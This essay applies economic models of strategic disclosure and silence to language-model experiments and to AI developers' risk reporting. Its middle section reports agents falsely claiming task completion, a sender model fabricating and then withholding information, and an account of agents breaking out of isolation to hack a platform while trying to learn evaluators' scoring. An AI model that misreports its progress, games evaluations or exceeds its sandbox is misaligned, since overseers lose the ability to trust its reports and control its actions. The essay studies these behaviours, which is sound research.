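All five left out more when there were more attributes. But the larger games also differed in their payoffs, in how the attributes correlated and in how many checks the receiver could make. Each claim also reduces the sender's payoff, which already gives the sender a reason to skip the less important claims. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attributes. It also doesn't test the effect of an unknown weighting, because both players know exactly how much each attribute matters to the other.

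One variation comes closer to the standard disclosure model. Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, and showed the receiver the true value of any attribute that Grok disclosed. Grok, whose prompt told it to maximize its payoff, mostly stopped fabricating and instead withheld information strategically, disclosing favorable attributes and leaving out others. The receiver's estimates were more accurate than in the original game.

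Receivers did little to discourage omission. With 24 attributes, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing ones at almost exactly the average they would have expected before any message. This was partly reasonable, because claims cost money and the sender didn't always want a high estimate. But such estimates give senders little reason to disclose below-average attributes, much as people's generous guesses did in the guessing game without feedback.

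Withholding information also takes some skill. In the Chameleon game, every player except one knows a secret word. Those who know it must give hints that identify them to one another without revealing the word to the odd one out. They don't know who that is, so here too the sender doesn't know what kind of receiver it faces. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), language models that knew the word won less than 6% of games in nearly every pairing. They often identified the odd one out, but usually lost because their hints had already revealed the word.

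None of the experiments described here tests the mechanism directly, because none uses a language model that can stay silent, can't lie, and doesn't know how the receiver weights the dimensions of quality.

### Whether the system cares what the overseer concludes

In *MixTalk*, the prompt gives the sender a payoff that depends on the receiver's beliefs. In ordinary use, an overseer has to infer from an agent's behavior whether the agent's goals depend on what the overseer believes.

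That inference is difficult. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) measured how accurately agents in nine deployments reported their progress on a scripted task. When the researchers withdrew a tool that the agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no nearer to being finished. An agent might respond this way because it wanted to look successful or because it confused finishing its own part with finishing the task.

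*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to varying what a sender knows about the evaluator's criterion. One AI system played a quest game that it could complete only by matching a target site with the right token. In some games, the researchers added a sentence explaining this and warning that declaring completion would not complete anything. False verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games without the sentence to none in 58 with it. Much of the drop came from the system stopping to give a verdict in 10 games instead of 43, though at the original rate of false verdicts per stop, ten stops would still have produced about four. The result suggests that concealing a criterion can affect what a system reports. But the added sentence explained what counted as success, whereas in Bond and Zeng's model the sender doesn't know which of several strengths the receiver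 values.

A system that doesn't know the criterion may try to find out. In July 2026, as Smyth and colleagues recount, OpenAI agents that should have been running in isolation hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators would score them. The agents acted as though the evaluators' criterion mattered to them, and they tried to learn it, which senders in the disclosure models can't do.

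The insurance motive also depends on the sender's attitude to risk, and none of these experiments measures whether a language model would accept a lower average rating to make its rating less variable. If training rewards an agent only when its work passes a check, its payoff may depend on whether its rating reaches a threshold. Silence could then be attractive or unattractive, depending on where the threshold is.

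### What developers leave out

A developer runs the tests, so it knows many of its model's scores, and it cares what customers, investors and regulators think. Lying is also risky. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models. They must publish some information about those risks but can redact it to protect trade secrets or security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as those concerns permit. Readers then at least know that the developer is withholding something, so it can't pass for one with nothing to report.

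Disclosure is still far from complete. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models and how they build them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the companies and criteria also changed. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index can't show whether the undisclosed results were bad, uneven or merely useful to competitors.

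Once a model is public, outsiders can run many of the missing tests themselves, but silence protects a developer for longer when the evidence comes from inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that it relied substantially on such internal evidence, including research evaluations and a survey of how staff used the models. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

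METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, is a clear recent case of withheld evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

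That explanation relies on the cost of disclosure rather than on quality having several dimensions, and the facts fit it. Anthropic let METR see the evidence and publish the verdict. If the company had mainly worried about how readers would weigh the news, it would have had more reason to hide the verdict, which anyone can understand, than the details, which rivals can use.

A second review supports the same conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Evidence about misalignment is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to speed up research. The comparison is uneven, though, because this review relied only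 on the company's internal risk report, while the assessment of acceleration drew on extensive internal data.

Anthropic's August report had also been vague about the speed-up. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Grossman's skeptical buyer would have guessed a number just under 2 from the public version alone, because a company whose research was 1.5 times as fast could have said "not yet by a factor of 1.6."

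The figure mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it covered was low, but considered it plausible they had already crossed the threshold. A company close to a threshold can have a reason to be vague even if readers care about only one number.

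Bond and Zeng's explanation might apply here, since an investor may welcome faster research while a regulator fears it. But their model predicts that companies at both extremes keep quiet while those in between publish, and one company's report isn't enough to test that.

The terms of an outside assessment also affect what a developer's silence reveals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, offered companies a "silent exit option." If a company could leave without readers finding out, readers could not distinguish it from one that METR had never approached. Such a promise may persuade hesitant companies to take part, but it also removes the suspicion that would otherwise push them to stay.

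### Telling the explanations apart

The possible reasons for silence make different predictions about which senders stay silent and what would persuade them to disclose.

| Reason for silence | Who stays silent | What should increase disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weighting | Senders with lopsided systems, while those with balanced systems of the same average quality report | Announcing the weighting |
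| Cost of disclosure | Senders whose evidence would help rivals or is expensive to produce, whatever the scores | Confidential review or cheaper reporting |
| Ignorance | Senders that ran no test or missed a failure | Running the test or signaling the failure clearly |
| Inattentive readers | Senders with poor results | Readers who visibly mark down missing results |

One could make the comparison suggested for health plans among AI developers by running the evaluations they left out. If developers fear an evaluator whose priorities they don't know, then among models with the same average score on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, those with more uneven scores should have both omitted more often. Developers who publish only the better score are selecting favorable evidence, which they could do even if they knew how the evaluator weighted the two. The comparison should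 cover developers with similar costs and similar things to hide from rivals, since the companies that build the most uneven models might also be the most secretive for other reasons.

An experimenter could test an AI system with the four types from the earlier example, A = (1,0), B = (0,1), C = (0.64,0.64) and D = (0,0), all equally common. A language model plays the sender and must either prove both attributes or stay silent. The receiver cares about only one attribute. In some games the experimenter tells the sender which one, and in others the sender knows only that the two are equally likely. The sender's payoff is either the receiver's rating or the square root of that rating. If the receiver is skeptical and the sender responds to its payoff, the theory predicts the following.

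| | Sender earns the rating | Sender earns its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Sender knows that attribute 1 counts | A and C disclose | A and C disclose |
| Sender doesn't know which attribute counts | A, B and C disclose | C discloses, and A and B may stay silent |

When attribute 1 counts, B gains nothing by disclosing because his rating would be 0, so the important comparison is A's behavior across the four cells. If A stayed silent in all of them, that would suggest the language model hadn't understood the game or had a habit of saying little. If A stayed silent only in the bottom-right cell, that would be evidence that A was insuring against an unknown weighting.

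Disclosure in that cell wouldn't refute the theory, since full disclosure is an equilibrium there too. The experimenter should therefore start some groups with a history in which A and B stayed silent, and let both players see the results of each round so that the receiver can learn what silence means. If the silence lasts, the experimenter can make D more common. Once D makes up more than half of the silent group, A and B should start to disclose, even though their attributes, the cost of disclosure and what they know about the receiver haven't changed.
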